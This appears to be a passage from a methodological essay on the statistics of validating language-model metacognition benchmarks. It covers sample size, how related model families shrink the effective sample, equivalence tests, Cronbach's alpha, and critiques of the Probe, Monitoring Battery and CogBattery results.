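Twenty models is a common target, and Oliveira sets it as the minimum for any claim about differences between models. Increasing the sample from eight models to 20 raises the power to detect a true correlation of 0.7 from 49% to 95%. Twenty models are also enough to confirm convergence if the observed correlation is at least 0.77. But they are too few to show that two tasks are distinct, because even an observed correlation of zero has an interval that reaches 0.44, above the limit of 0.40. Unreliable scores also reduce power. If noise shrinks a true correlation of 0.80 to 0.49, as in the earlier example from the Atlas, the power to detect it with 20 models is only about 60%.

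Oliveira planned to start testing at least 20 models in August 2026, once a pilot had shown that the revised marking rules worked. No results from that panel appear to have been published by early December 2026. If 20 models gave the same rank correlation of 0.643 with MMLU, Bonett and Wright's interval would run from 0.24 to 0.86. Oliveira also wants the models to come from at least ten training lines, since 20 closely related models would provide less information than the formula assumes.

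## Allowing for models that are related

The Probe's eight models come from only five developers. Models from one developer often share training data and post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and may affect how it reports confidence. Successive versions of the same model may share even more. Models from different developers can also be similar because of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, point out that most new models inherit data or initial weights from existing ones. Eight related models may therefore provide only as much information as five unrelated ones.

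Other fields have the same difficulty. Francis Galton noted in 1889 that societies with a shared history are not independent cases. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) traces how anthropologists, biologists and linguists have since dealt with "Galton's Problem".

### Evidence that related models behave alike

The Profile Atlas has the most relevant evidence. Cacioli took each model's AUROCs in the six subject groups and subtracted the model's own average to get a profile of where its monitoring is relatively good or bad. On average, profiles correlated at 0.406 between models in the same family and 0.091 between models in different families. Randomly reshuffling the family labels almost never produced a difference this large (p = 0.0001). But when Cacioli tested six families separately and corrected for the number of tests, only Anthropic's eight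 models were significantly more alike. Individual profiles are unreliable, so these tests could easily miss a real resemblance.

Overall AUROCs cluster by family too. Anthropic's models range from 0.708 to 0.806 and average 0.777, while Google's five Gemma models average 0.573. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this clustering on a scale from 0, where models in the same family are no more alike than unrelated models, to 1, where models in the same family all have the same score. The published family averages and ranges imply an ICC of roughly 0.45 for overall AUROC, although seven families are too few for a precise estimate.

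*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models agreed more, even across developers. On a second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated link between them. A developer's name is therefore an imperfect guide to which models are related.

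Smaller studies have found mixed evidence of family effects. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by their effect on each model's responses. The rankings for two OpenAI models correlated at 0.44, while the correlations for all other pairs were close to zero. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors in numerical estimates were not distinguishably more correlated within families than between them.

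Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that even 32 judges were worth only about two. But on the same answers, a measure of the variety in the judges' deviations from human opinion gave effective sizes of 4.2 to 6.5, so a panel's effective size depends on what the researcher wants to estimate.

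These vote counts don't apply to a correlation between two tasks. A question that misleads every model lowers all their scores equally, which doesn't change the correlation. The relevant quantity is how much more alike models are within families than between them, and that difference can be modest. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that process both images and text, found that errors correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them.

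### An effective sample size for correlations

Suppose that two scores each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models, and that they are unrelated. Their correlation is then roughly the average of the product x × y over the models. For two models in the same family, the x scores correlate at ICCx and the y scores at ICCy. Because x and y are unrelated, the two models' products correlate at ICCx × ICCy. In a family of m models, each product is correlated in this way with m − 1 others, which increases the variance of the average by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICCx × ICCy. Dividing N by this factor gives the effective sample size:

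effective N = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ICCx × ICCy)

*A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) gives an equivalent factor for regression slopes. *Sampling variance of Pearson r in a two-level design* (Pustejovsky, 2018) derives the factor for correlations when the two ICCs are equal, and suggests using the effective N instead of N in Fisher's standard error.

For 20 models in families of about three, with both ICCs at 0.7, the factor is 1 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.98, so the effective N is 10.1. The interval around a correlation of zero widens from ±0.44 to ±0.63. A researcher who used the narrower interval would find a significant correlation between unrelated tasks about 20% of the time instead of 5%. The result depends strongly on the ICCs:

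| Both ICCs | Effective N of 20 models in families of three | Interval around zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | ±0.44 |
| 0.3 | 16.9 | ±0.48 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | ±0.54 |
| 0.7 | 10.1 | ±0.63 |
| 0.9 | 7.6 | ±0.72 |
| 1 | 6.7 | ±0.77 |

In the last row, the effective N equals the number of families. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Intraclass Correlation* explains the equivalent case in medicine, where everyone in a cluster has the same outcome and sampling one person is as informative as sampling them all. If either ICC is zero, clustering doesn't reduce the effective N, however strongly the other score clusters. An average is more sensitive to clustering than a correlation, because its formula contains one ICC instead of the product of two ICCs. With an ICC of 0.7, the average score of these 20 models is only as precise as an average from 8.3 unrelated models.

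When families differ in size, m becomes the sum of the squared family sizes divided by N. The Probe's families have 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 models, so m is (9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/8 = 2. If both ICCs are 0.7, the effective N is 8/1.49 = 5.4, and the interval around a correlation of zero widens from ±0.70 to ±0.85. Counting Gemma as a separate family from Gemini, as Cacioli does, raises the effective N to 6.4. If a second score in the Atlas clustered by family as much as overall AUROC seems to, the effective N for its 33 models would be about 17.

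The formula assumes that all members of a family are equally alike, that different families are independent, and that the ICCs are known. Few benchmark builders will have good estimates of the ICCs, so they should report results for several plausible values. The formula is also a large-sample approximation, so it is less reliable when the effective N is only 5.

It also assumes that the true correlation is close to zero or, in Pustejovsky's version, that it is the same within families as between them. Either assumption could easily be false. If some developers train their models both to rate confidence carefully and to withdraw doubtful answers, the two tasks will correlate across developers even if they don't correlate among any one developer's models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) therefore also reports correlations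 within each family. With two or three models per family, such correlations are nearly useless on their own.

### Treating the family as the unit

Resampling whole families avoids guessing an ICC. For CogBattery, Hou and colleagues bootstrapped the panel's 23 families 5,000 times, keeping every model in each family drawn. On the confidence-rating task, the models' average AUROC was 0.141 below the humans', with an interval from 0.105 to 0.196. The method works less well when a few families supply most of the models.

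Averaging the scores within each family is simpler because it leaves one point per family, so the ordinary formulas apply. However, it discards differences within families and gives a family with one model as much weight as a family with eight.

Leaving out one family at a time shows whether a result depends on a single developer. In CogBattery, the AUROC gap stayed between 0.132 and 0.164 whichever family Hou and colleagues removed. Grouping the tasks by the ability they were designed to test improved predictions for unseen families by only 3%, and that gain depended partly on the DeepSeek-R family.

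The Probe's correlation between T1-CC and T4-CR shows how these choices affect a small panel:

| Method | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models, treated as independent | −0.52 | −0.90 to 0.29 |
| Eight models, with an effective N of 5.4 | −0.52 | −0.95 to 0.60 |
| Averages for the five developers | −0.49 | −0.96 to 0.69 |
| Leaving out one developer at a time | −0.29 to −0.63 | |

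The correlation is weakest without Google, whose models include Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A mixed model keeps every language model in the analysis and estimates an offset for each family alongside the relation of interest. Hou and colleagues used one to estimate that AUROC rises by 0.123 for each tenfold increase in model size (interval 0.060 to 0.187). *Computational Typology* (2025), which covers similar methods for human languages, notes that family offsets capture only part of the effect of shared descent because they ignore the structure inside each family. Two consecutive versions of Claude Opus may be more alike than either is to an older Claude Haiku. Linguists and biologists increasingly use a family tree instead, so that the expected similarity between two cases depends on how closely they are related.

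PhyloLM builds such a tree for language models from their outputs. Yax and colleagues gave each model 128 short text openings, sampled 32 continuations of each (4,096 short queries per model), and compared the first four characters. The method treats models that often continue the same text in the same way as close relatives. It correctly reconstructed the known relations among five models of the Mistral family. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, it recovered most known families, though the distances are slightly biased for closed models.

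Such a tree, based on text, is a reasonable check on family labels, but it may be a poor guide to how similar two models' monitoring scores are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models answered open-ended prompts, using how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by two models' answers. Pairs whose answers differed more gave the same wrong answers less often on ten benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and similarity in meaning, but the average partial correlation was only −0.22.

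### Why five families are too few

All of these methods rely on having many families. Cameron and Miller report simulations of tests that use standard errors allowing for clustering. At the 5% level, these tests should wrongly find an effect 5% of the time, but they did so 6.8% of the time with 30 clusters, 8.1% with 20, 11.8% with 10 and 20.8% with five. Clusters of unequal size make the problem worse, and most panels have them.

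Resampling five families is even less reliable than resampling eight models, because an average draw contains only 3.4 different families. For the Probe, about 3% of draws contain just two different models, repeated several times, so the correlation is exactly 1 or −1. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every family and randomly chooses, for each one, whether to reverse the sign of all its residuals (the differences between observed and predicted scores). But five families allow only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, which form 16 mirror-image pairs, so the smallest p-value the method can establish is about 1/16, or 0.06. A variant with six possible weights per family gives finer p-values, but it still relies on only five families.

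A mixed model would have to estimate the variation between families using only five offsets, and in the Probe three of those come from a single model each. Family averages give valid confidence intervals if the averages are roughly normal, but with five points a correlation must reach 0.88 for its interval to exclude zero. With so few families, a builder can report the wide interval and describe the individual models, but can't establish a relation between tasks unless the correlation is very strong.

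### Cheap ways to enlarge a panel

A benchmark builder with too few models can add relatives of those already tested, but each addition to a family contributes less than the one before. With both ICCs at 0.7, a family of two counts as 1.34 effective models, a family of three counts as 1.52, and no family counts as more than about 2. Twenty models in pairs, which would just meet Oliveira's planned minimum of ten training lines, have an effective N of 13.4, but twenty models in families of five have an effective N of only 6.8.

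| Addition | What it helps to test | Value for a correlation between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A model from a new family | Any claim about the panel | High |
| Checkpoints and successive versions | Whether two scores change together as training changes | Low to moderate |
| Other sizes of the same model | Whether a pattern holds for small and large models | Low to moderate, and size may affect both scores |
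| Quantised copies | Whether a score survives compression | Almost none |
| Prompt variants and reruns | Reliability and sensitivity to wording | None as extra models |

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. If a stage of training raises scores on one monitoring task but leaves the other unchanged, that suggests the tasks depend on different things, although the evidence comes from only one training run. Successive versions of a model allow similar comparisons. In the Atlas, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798 between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, then hardly changed up to Opus 4.7, so adding Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to a panel that already includes 4.5 would mostly duplicate a data point.

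Models of different sizes can also have similar scores. The Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters have AUROCs of 0.498, 0.505 and 0.565, while the newer Gemma 4 31B reaches 0.771. Where size does affect scores, it may raise them on both tasks and create a correlation unrelated to monitoring.

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and the copy usually behaves much like the original. Suppose a builder adds three quantised copies of each of eight unrelated models, with ICCs of 0.95. The panel grows from 8 models to 32, but its effective N rises only to 8.6. Treating the 32 models as independent would give an interval around zero of ±0.35 instead of the correct ±0.68, and nearly 40% of unrelated task pairs would appear significantly correlated.

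Prompt variants and reruns are repeated measurements of one model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91 on the main dataset, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. When Cacioli reran GLM-5, the ranking of its six subject groups correlated at 0.77 with the ranking from the first run, which helps show how stable its profile is. A builder should average such repeats into one score per model, which makes the score more reliable but leaves N unchanged.

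## Testing convergent validity

Designing a comparison between two measures of monitoring is harder than computing their correlation, because the measures can agree or disagree for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

### Designing the comparison

1. Choose two measures that differ in method, such as stated confidence and keep-or-withdraw choices. Write down the smallest correlation that will count as agreement, here 0.50 as in the earlier example.
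2. Run both on the same models and, if possible, the same questions. Collect the answer first, then ask for each response in a separate conversation, so that neither response affects the other.
3. Score both with the same statistic, such as AUROC.
4. Correlate the two sets of scores across models, allow for related models in the interval, and compare the whole interval with the threshold.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a design of this kind. Four models answered 1,000 four-choice questions. In a separate pass, each model received the question, the options and its own answer, and chose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The models could abstain only in later phases, so the option to abstain could not affect the confidence ratings.

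If both methods use the same questions, a marking error affects both scores and can make them agree more than they should. A benchmark builder can check for this by scoring one method on the odd-numbered questions and the other on the even-numbered ones. If the correlation falls by more than the shorter tests would explain, shared errors probably caused part of the agreement.

The builder should also choose the statistic in advance. Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers are identical.

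Two measures can also agree because they share something other than monitoring. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones on every dataset, but its main conclusion is that stated confidence tracks the later decision to commit more closely than it tracks correctness. Stated confidence and abstention could therefore correlate because both reflect a model's readiness to commit. Adding a measure that requires no commitment, such as token probability, helps guard against this.

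### The Probe's two confidence tasks

Across the eight models, the Probe's two confidence tasks, T1-CC and T4-CR, correlate at −0.52. The whole interval is below 0.50, so by the rule above they fail to converge. That verdict depends on details of the scoring and the panel:

| Version | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | −0.52 | −0.90 to 0.29 |
| Without Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.18 | −0.82 to 0.66 |
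| With Flash's two mismarked answers corrected | −0.31 | −0.83 to 0.50 |
| With rank correlations for T1-CC | −0.04 | −0.72 to 0.68 |
| Without the T4-CR penalties | 0.00 | −0.70 to 0.70 |

Every interval except the first reaches 0.50, so the data neither confirm nor refute convergence.

The negative correlation appears to come from the T4-CR penalties, since adding them back removes it (last row). Oliveira reports penalties of 26 to 30 points for the four models whose T4-CR ratings barely vary. Three of them, Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen, have the three highest T1-CC scores, so the penalties lower the T4-CR scores of the models that do best on T1-CC.

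The published figures are not fully consistent, though. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same rating throughout and got eight of the 12 questions right, so it can score at most 78 before penalties and 48 after them, but its published score is 62. Using 78 for DeepSeek-R1 in the version without penalties gives a correlation of 0.20.

Even a precise correlation between these tasks would be a poor test of convergence. The tasks use nearly the same method, since both collect a number on a scale, and their scoring rules measure different things. Scoring both by AUROC would remove that difference, but only four models have T4-CR ratings that vary enough to compare. The Probe would need a task that elicits more varied responses.

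### Keep-or-withdraw choices against stated confidence

The strongest available test uses the 20 models evaluated on both the Monitoring Battery and the Profile Atlas. Cacioli combined each model's keep-or-withdraw and betting choices into one AUROC, based on 452 two-choice questions, and compared it with the AUROC of the model's stated confidence on MMLU. The rank correlation between the two AUROCs was 0.00.

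Cacioli also ran the comparison using only the keep-or-withdraw choices. The correlation was −0.07 with the Atlas and 0.07 with the separate set of 500 MMLU questions. These results add little independent evidence because they reuse the same battery responses.

Some models did well in one format and badly in the other. The three Gemma 3 models in the battery passed its validity screen, but their stated confidence on MMLU had AUROCs of only 0.498 to 0.565. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen's thinking model did not pass, yet their AUROCs on MMLU were 0.745 to 0.769. The first version of the Atlas reported that models which passed the screen kept their standing when the format changed, but Cacioli has withdrawn that claim.

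With 20 independent models, an observed correlation of zero would have a confidence interval from −0.44 to 0.44, which excludes the threshold of 0.50. But the models come from seven families, and if battery scores cluster by family as much as Atlas scores seem to (an ICC of about 0.45), the effective N falls to 13.8 and the interval widens. Unreliable scores also weaken the test by shrinking correlations. The Atlas score has a reliability of 0.93, and Cacioli reports 0.68 for the battery, a rough figure because it includes the faulty free-text track.

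| Allowance | Largest true correlation still compatible with the data |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Related models | 0.53 |
| Unreliable scores | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.67 |

The test therefore rules out strong agreement but not moderate agreement. With these reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.80 would appear as about 0.64, which is outside even the wider interval. The result also depends on R1, which has the lowest battery score in the panel, based on only six errors, but the third-highest MMLU score. Without R1, the rank correlation would be between about 0.10 and 0.16, and the upper limit of the unadjusted interval would rise to between 0.53 and 0.57.

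A defender of the battery could reply that the battery and MMLU differ in their questions as well as their response format. The battery adapts psychology experiments on topics such as attention and social reasoning, while MMLU consists of exam questions. A model might monitor itself well on one kind of question and badly on the other.

AUROCs from the two MMLU samples correlated at 0.88, so drawing a new sample of questions does not explain the result. Changing the subject also leaves a clear correlation. In the scores Cacioli publishes for the same 20 models, AUROCs on applied professional subjects and formal reasoning have a rank correlation of 0.61 (interval 0.19 to 0.84). However, both comparisons use the same rating format throughout, so part of the agreement may be a method effect.

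The reply is therefore reasonable but untested. Collecting confidence ratings from the same models on the battery's 452 questions would test it, and would take 9,040 new responses. A smaller test may already be possible, because some items in one 90-question track of the battery ask for both a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a keep-or-withdraw choice. But both responses come from the same conversation, so they might agree only because the first influenced the second. Whichever explanation is right, a model's battery score cannot be used in place of its stated-confidence score on MMLU.

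People's bets and ratings can differ too. In 2010 Zoltán Dienes and Anil Seth compared them on the kind of grammar task that CogBattery later adapted, and found that the bets depended on how risk-averse people were.

### Stated confidence against token probabilities

For CogBattery, Hou and colleagues reran the 51 models that answer without a reasoning stage. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option out of the two available, and compared it with the confidence the model stated for the same answer. For 41 models, both probabilities were readable on at least 40 of the 80 items, a cut-off the researchers chose after seeing the data.

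For those 41 models, the average AUROC was 0.763 for token probabilities and 0.569 for stated confidence, and token probabilities did better in 39 of them. Across all 48 models with a computable token AUROC, the average was 0.705, close to the human average of 0.714 for stated confidence. The models' token probabilities therefore contained information about correctness that was mostly missing from their stated confidence.

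Convergence depends on the correlation, across the panel of models, between the AUROCs from the two methods, which can't be calculated from the averages. A difference in averages is therefore not evidence against convergence. If every model scored 0.19 higher with token probabilities, the two methods would still rank the models identically.

Hou and colleagues also correlated the two signals across items within each model. The median correlation was 0.16, which is low but should be compared with the correlation expected from the AUROCs. If both signals are roughly normal and two-thirds of the answers are right, an AUROC of 0.569 corresponds to a correlation with correctness of about 0.12, and an AUROC of 0.763 to about 0.43. If the signals are also related only through correctness, the expected correlation between them is the product, 0.05. The observed 0.16 is only a little higher, so the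 two signals seem to have little in common. This may be partly because the ratings are coarse and many answers tie.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with other methods. It compares stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers and with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Across 30 combinations of experimental conditions, the three did not behave like interchangeable measures of one quantity. Agreement among repeated answers had about twice the resolution of stated confidence but required about ten times as much computation.

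A benchmark builder should therefore name the signal in the claim, as in "Stated confidence separates this model's right and wrong answers poorly," which others can check. The broader claim that the model monitors itself poorly would need similar results from other signals, and for many of the CogBattery models the token probabilities suggest the opposite.

### The inverted-ranking claim

Cacioli's Monitoring Battery paper reports that the models' ranking by accuracy is roughly the reverse of their ranking by sensitivity. It cites an earlier study that found the same reversal in four small open-weight models, using token probabilities on 224,000 trials. Citing Campbell and Fiske, the paper argues that finding the same pattern with different models, items and methods is preliminary evidence of construct validity.

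Campbell and Fiske's method requires applying both measures to the same cases. Two studies of different models can show whether sensitivity relates to accuracy in the same way under both methods, but not whether the methods would rank the same models similarly. Both methods could find that sensitivity tends to be lower in more accurate models, even if their sensitivity scores hardly correlate with each other.

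The battery's own data also show little reversal. Cacioli reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and the average withdraw delta and describes the two as approximately independent. The Fisher interval for 20 models runs from −0.30 to 0.56, whereas a full reversal would be −1. Even among the 12 models Cacioli selects for the "inverted leaderboard", the rank correlation is only −0.19. For example, GLM-5 ranks first on accuracy and ninth on sensitivity, while GPT-5.4 nano is near the bottom on both.

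Cacioli (2026) has since withdrawn the reversal reported in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, in a third version dated 30 July. The software that marked the answers often rejected a correct answer if it was part of a longer sentence. Compared with 1,200 human judgements, it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. A better marking rule raised measured accuracy by 2.7 to 13.3 points, depending on the model.

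Mistral, which had appeared to have the lowest accuracy and the most informative confidence, changed the most, falling from first to third of the four models on informativeness. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness changed from −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of questions, and was 0.00 on the other. With four models, a correlation of −0.80 has an exact p-value of 0.33. These figures may change again, because 18.4% of the answers that the new rule rejects are correct.

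Cacioli also dropped the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which the battery paper cites as part of the reversal. The ratio requires a two-choice decision, and these questions were open-ended. The battery paper lists Qwen-7B and Llama-3.1-8B among the four models, but the study itself used two versions of Llama-3-8B along with Mistral and Gemma.

The battery paper's April 2026 text still includes the argument. In November, Cacioli announced a revision because of the errors in the free-text track. Those errors don't affect the reversed ranking, which uses the other five tracks, but withdrawing the result removes the ranking's outside support.

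### Cronbach's alpha across tasks

Cronbach's alpha summarises how strongly a set of tasks correlate with one another. For k tasks with equal variances and an average correlation of r, it is:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Cacioli reports an alpha of 0.54 across the battery's six tracks, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.16. The paper doesn't specify whether the alpha was computed from withdraw deltas or from task scores, which are plain accuracy on four of the tracks. Oliveira reports an alpha of 0.56 across the Probe's five tasks, and the average correlation in the published scores is 0.22.

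Cacioli argues that the middling value fits the theory, because a high alpha would indicate that all the tracks measure the same construct, whereas research on people suggests that monitoring is partly domain-specific. Oliveira similarly describes 0.56 as moderate but not validating, because the Probe's tasks are meant to produce diverging results.

An alpha of 0.54 supports the theory only if some other value would have counted against it. An alpha of 0.10 would have fitted domain-specific monitoring at least as well. An alpha of 0.90 would contradict the prediction as Cacioli words it, but it would also be welcome evidence that a battery named after monitoring measures one thing. The paper doesn't give the range that the theory predicts. In the limitations, Cacioli also uses the 0.54 for the opposite purpose, citing "moderate internal consistency" as a partial answer to the worry that the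 choices reflect response style. That doesn't help much, because a consistent response style can also raise alpha. For example, if alpha was computed from withdraw deltas, a model that keeps every answer would score zero on every track.

For example, a builder could have predicted an average correlation between 0.20 and 0.50, which corresponds to an alpha between 0.60 and 0.86 for six tasks. The battery's alpha of 0.54 is just below that range. But with 20 models, Feldt's formula gives an interval from about 0.14 to 0.79, so the result would have been inconclusive. With only eight models, as in the Probe, the interval for the same alpha would be about −0.22 to 0.90.

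Very different patterns of correlation can also produce the same alpha. Six tasks give an alpha of 0.54 if every pair correlates at 0.16, or if the tasks form two unrelated groups of three with correlations of 0.41 inside each group. The first pattern suggests one weak common factor, while the second suggests two separate factors. Adding tasks raises alpha even if their correlations stay the same, so 12 tasks with an average correlation of 0.16 would reach 0.70.

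Leaving out T1-CC raises alpha in the Probe from 0.56 to 0.67. T1-CC comes closest to measuring sensitivity, so the other four tasks probably have something other than sensitivity in common. Predicting which pairs of tasks should correlate, and how strongly, would have been a much better test than a single alpha.

### Human evidence on a general ability

The defence of a middling alpha relies on evidence from humans, which is mixed. Cacioli cites two papers for the view that metacognition is specific to each domain. In the first, Stephen Fleming and colleagues (2014) found that people with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex were worse than others at judging their own answers on a visual task, but not on a memory task.

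The second, a 2018 review by Marion Rouault and colleagues, is more cautious than the citation suggests. Rouault and colleagues found that people who monitored themselves well when using one sense, such as sight, tended to do so with others. They found no correlation between how well people monitored their perception and how well they monitored their memory, but warned that the studies may have been too small to detect one. Psychologists thus faced the same sample-size problem, even though they had many more people than any benchmark has models.

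In 2020, Audrey Mazancieux and colleagues tested 181 people on four kinds of task and found that their metacognitive efficiency was positively correlated across tasks. They took this as support for a general factor, comparable to the one in intelligence research. Hou and colleagues use the same people's answers to general-knowledge questions as the human reference for CogBattery's confidence-rating task.

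These results are compatible with a partly general ability, so a modest correlation between monitoring on different subjects would be unsurprising in models too. They do less to explain why a benchmark's scores would disagree when only the response format changes. Domain specificity concerns the questions' subject, so it cannot explain why a model would separate its right and wrong answers well by rating them but badly by withdrawing them when the questions are the same. A response policy could explain this, but the score would then partly measure that policy. This is the main reason to use the same questions for both formats.

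## Testing discriminant validity

A monitoring task is useful only if it measures something that other benchmarks miss. Researchers usually try to show this by finding a near-zero correlation with those benchmarks, but that is weak evidence in a small panel. With eight models, even an observed correlation of zero is consistent with a true correlation of up to 0.70, as shown earlier.

### How low is low enough

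Freiesleben describes discriminant analysis as checking that scores for one capability are uncorrelated with scores for theoretically distinct ones. That standard is stricter than necessary, because measures of different things can still be correlated, as people's height and weight are.

Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, propose a more workable definition, in which two measures of supposedly distinct constructs have discriminant validity if the absolute value of their correlation, corrected for measurement error, is low enough to treat them as measuring different things. In the organisational research they reviewed, some studies accepted a correlation not significantly different from 0 as evidence of discriminant validity, and others accepted one significantly different from 1. With few participants, the first standard is easier to meet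 and the second is harder, whatever the true correlation.

A benchmark builder therefore has to choose a limit and show that the true correlation is below it. The limit here is 0.40, as in the earlier examples.

### The equivalence test

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the correlation is zero. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that it is at least as large as the limit, so the researcher has to provide evidence that it is small. The most common version consists of two one-sided tests. For a limit b and an observed correlation r, the result passes if both of these are true:

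√(N − 3) × (atanh r + atanh b) > 1.645

√(N − 3) × (atanh r − atanh b) < −1.645

The first line rules out correlations of −b or lower, and the second rules out correlations of b or higher. Together they amount to checking that the 90% Fisher interval lies entirely between −b and b. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided with a 5% error rate.

With 20 models, a limit of 0.40 and an observed correlation of zero, the two values are 1.747 and −1.747, so the result just passes. If the observed correlation is 0.05 instead, the second value is −1.54 and the result fails.

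| N | Observed correlations that pass | Chance of passing if the true correlation is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 0% |
| 12 | None | 0% |
| 20 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 8% |
| 33 | −0.12 to 0.12 | 50% |
| 54 | −0.19 to 0.19 | 83% |

For a correlation limit of b, a panel needs at least 3 + (1.645 / atanh b)² models, rounded up, to be able to pass. This minimum is 19 for a limit of 0.40. Shieh (2021), in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, gives minimums of 32 for a limit of 0.30 and 69 for 0.20. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true correlation is zero, a panel needs 51 models for a limit of 0.40. Shieh calculates 93 for 0.30 and 212 for 0.20.

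Shieh recommends a different test, which sets the cut-off so that the error rate is exactly 5% when the true correlation is at the limit. A panel of eight can then pass if the observed correlation is between about −0.04 and 0.04. But only 8% of panels would pass if the true correlation were zero, compared with 5% if it were 0.40, so passing would be very weak evidence that the true correlation is within the limit.

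A higher limit is easier to meet. A limit of 0.80 might be reasonable if the claim is only that two tasks are not near-duplicates, and with eight models, an observed correlation between −0.35 and 0.35 would meet it. This only works if the scores are reliable. If both tasks have a reliability of 0.70, a true correlation of 0.80 produces an observed correlation of 0.56 on average, and no result from eight models can show that the correlation lies between −0.56 and 0.56.

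Because the limit matters, researchers should choose it before they see the data. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, a psychology paper, preregistered limits of ±0.15. Using those limits would take at least 122 models, so a benchmark builder will usually have to accept wider ones.

### The Probe's orthogonality rule

One of Oliveira's three hypotheses was that T1-CC and T2-EV are "orthogonal", meaning uncorrelated. His rule requires the correlation to be no higher than 0.40 and its confidence interval to include zero.

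The second condition wrongly treats an interval that includes zero as evidence of discriminant validity. Such an interval is a sign of uncertainty, and it gets wider when there are fewer models. The table gives the approximate chance of meeting both conditions.

| N | True correlation 0 | True correlation 0.3 | True correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 60% | 39% |
| 20 | 93% | 68% | 30% |
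| 54 | 95% | 40% | 2% |
| 200 | 95% | 1% | under 1% |

Two tasks with a true correlation of 0.5 would pass about four times in ten with eight models. With 200 models, tasks with a true correlation of 0.3 would almost always fail, even though 0.3 is below Oliveira's limit. The rule also limits negative correlations only through the interval, so a correlation of −0.65 across eight models would count as orthogonal.

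Oliveira reports a correlation of −0.11 across the eight models, but his published scores give 0.44 (0.43 if calculated from ranks). Scores from the previous version of T2-EV give 0.07, so they don't explain the difference.

Oliveira's own principal component analysis also supports the higher figure. The components and their sizes largely determine the correlations between tasks, and the components he published are possible only if T1-CC and T2-EV correlate at between about 0.4 and 0.7. The −0.11 may come from an earlier version of T1-CC, since he revised that task's marking rules repeatedly, but the paper doesn't explain the negative figure.

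On the published scores, then, the hypothesis fails by its own rule, although eight models are too few to settle the question.

The human data are more informative. Oliveira reports a correlation of −0.14 among people, with a 95% interval from −0.40 to 0.14, which implies about 51 participants. The 90% interval is roughly −0.36 to 0.10, so the result passes an equivalence test with a limit of 0.40. But the human version had only 30 questions across all five tasks, so its scores are noisy, and noise alone would pull the correlation towards zero.

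### Judging afterwards and deciding beforehand

The same test applies to Cacioli's claim that retrospective monitoring (judging an answer after giving it) and prospective regulation (deciding beforehand whether to answer) are dissociable, so a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Across 20 models, the correlation between the two is 0.17, with a 90% interval from −0.22 to 0.52, so it fails an equivalence test with any limit below 0.52. The rank correlation is −0.14.

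The two measures also aren't comparable. The retrospective one, the withdraw delta, measures how well a model's choices separate its right and wrong answers. The prospective one is the share of questions the model chooses to answer directly, without a hint. That share describes a policy and doesn't depend on whether the model chose well or how its answers were marked, so the marking errors in the free-text track don't affect it.

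Cacioli's evidence comes mainly from individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest withdraw delta (39.4 percentage points) but answers 98.6% of the questions directly, so Cacioli describes it as monitoring without regulating. But a correct direct answer earns full credit and an answer with a hint earns half, so answering directly is better whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Sonnet's score of 0.910 implies it answered 71 of the 72 questions directly and the software marked about 65 of those as right. Answering nearly everything directly was therefore a good policy for Sonnet, and even a model that could predict its own errors very well would have had few reasons to ask for help.

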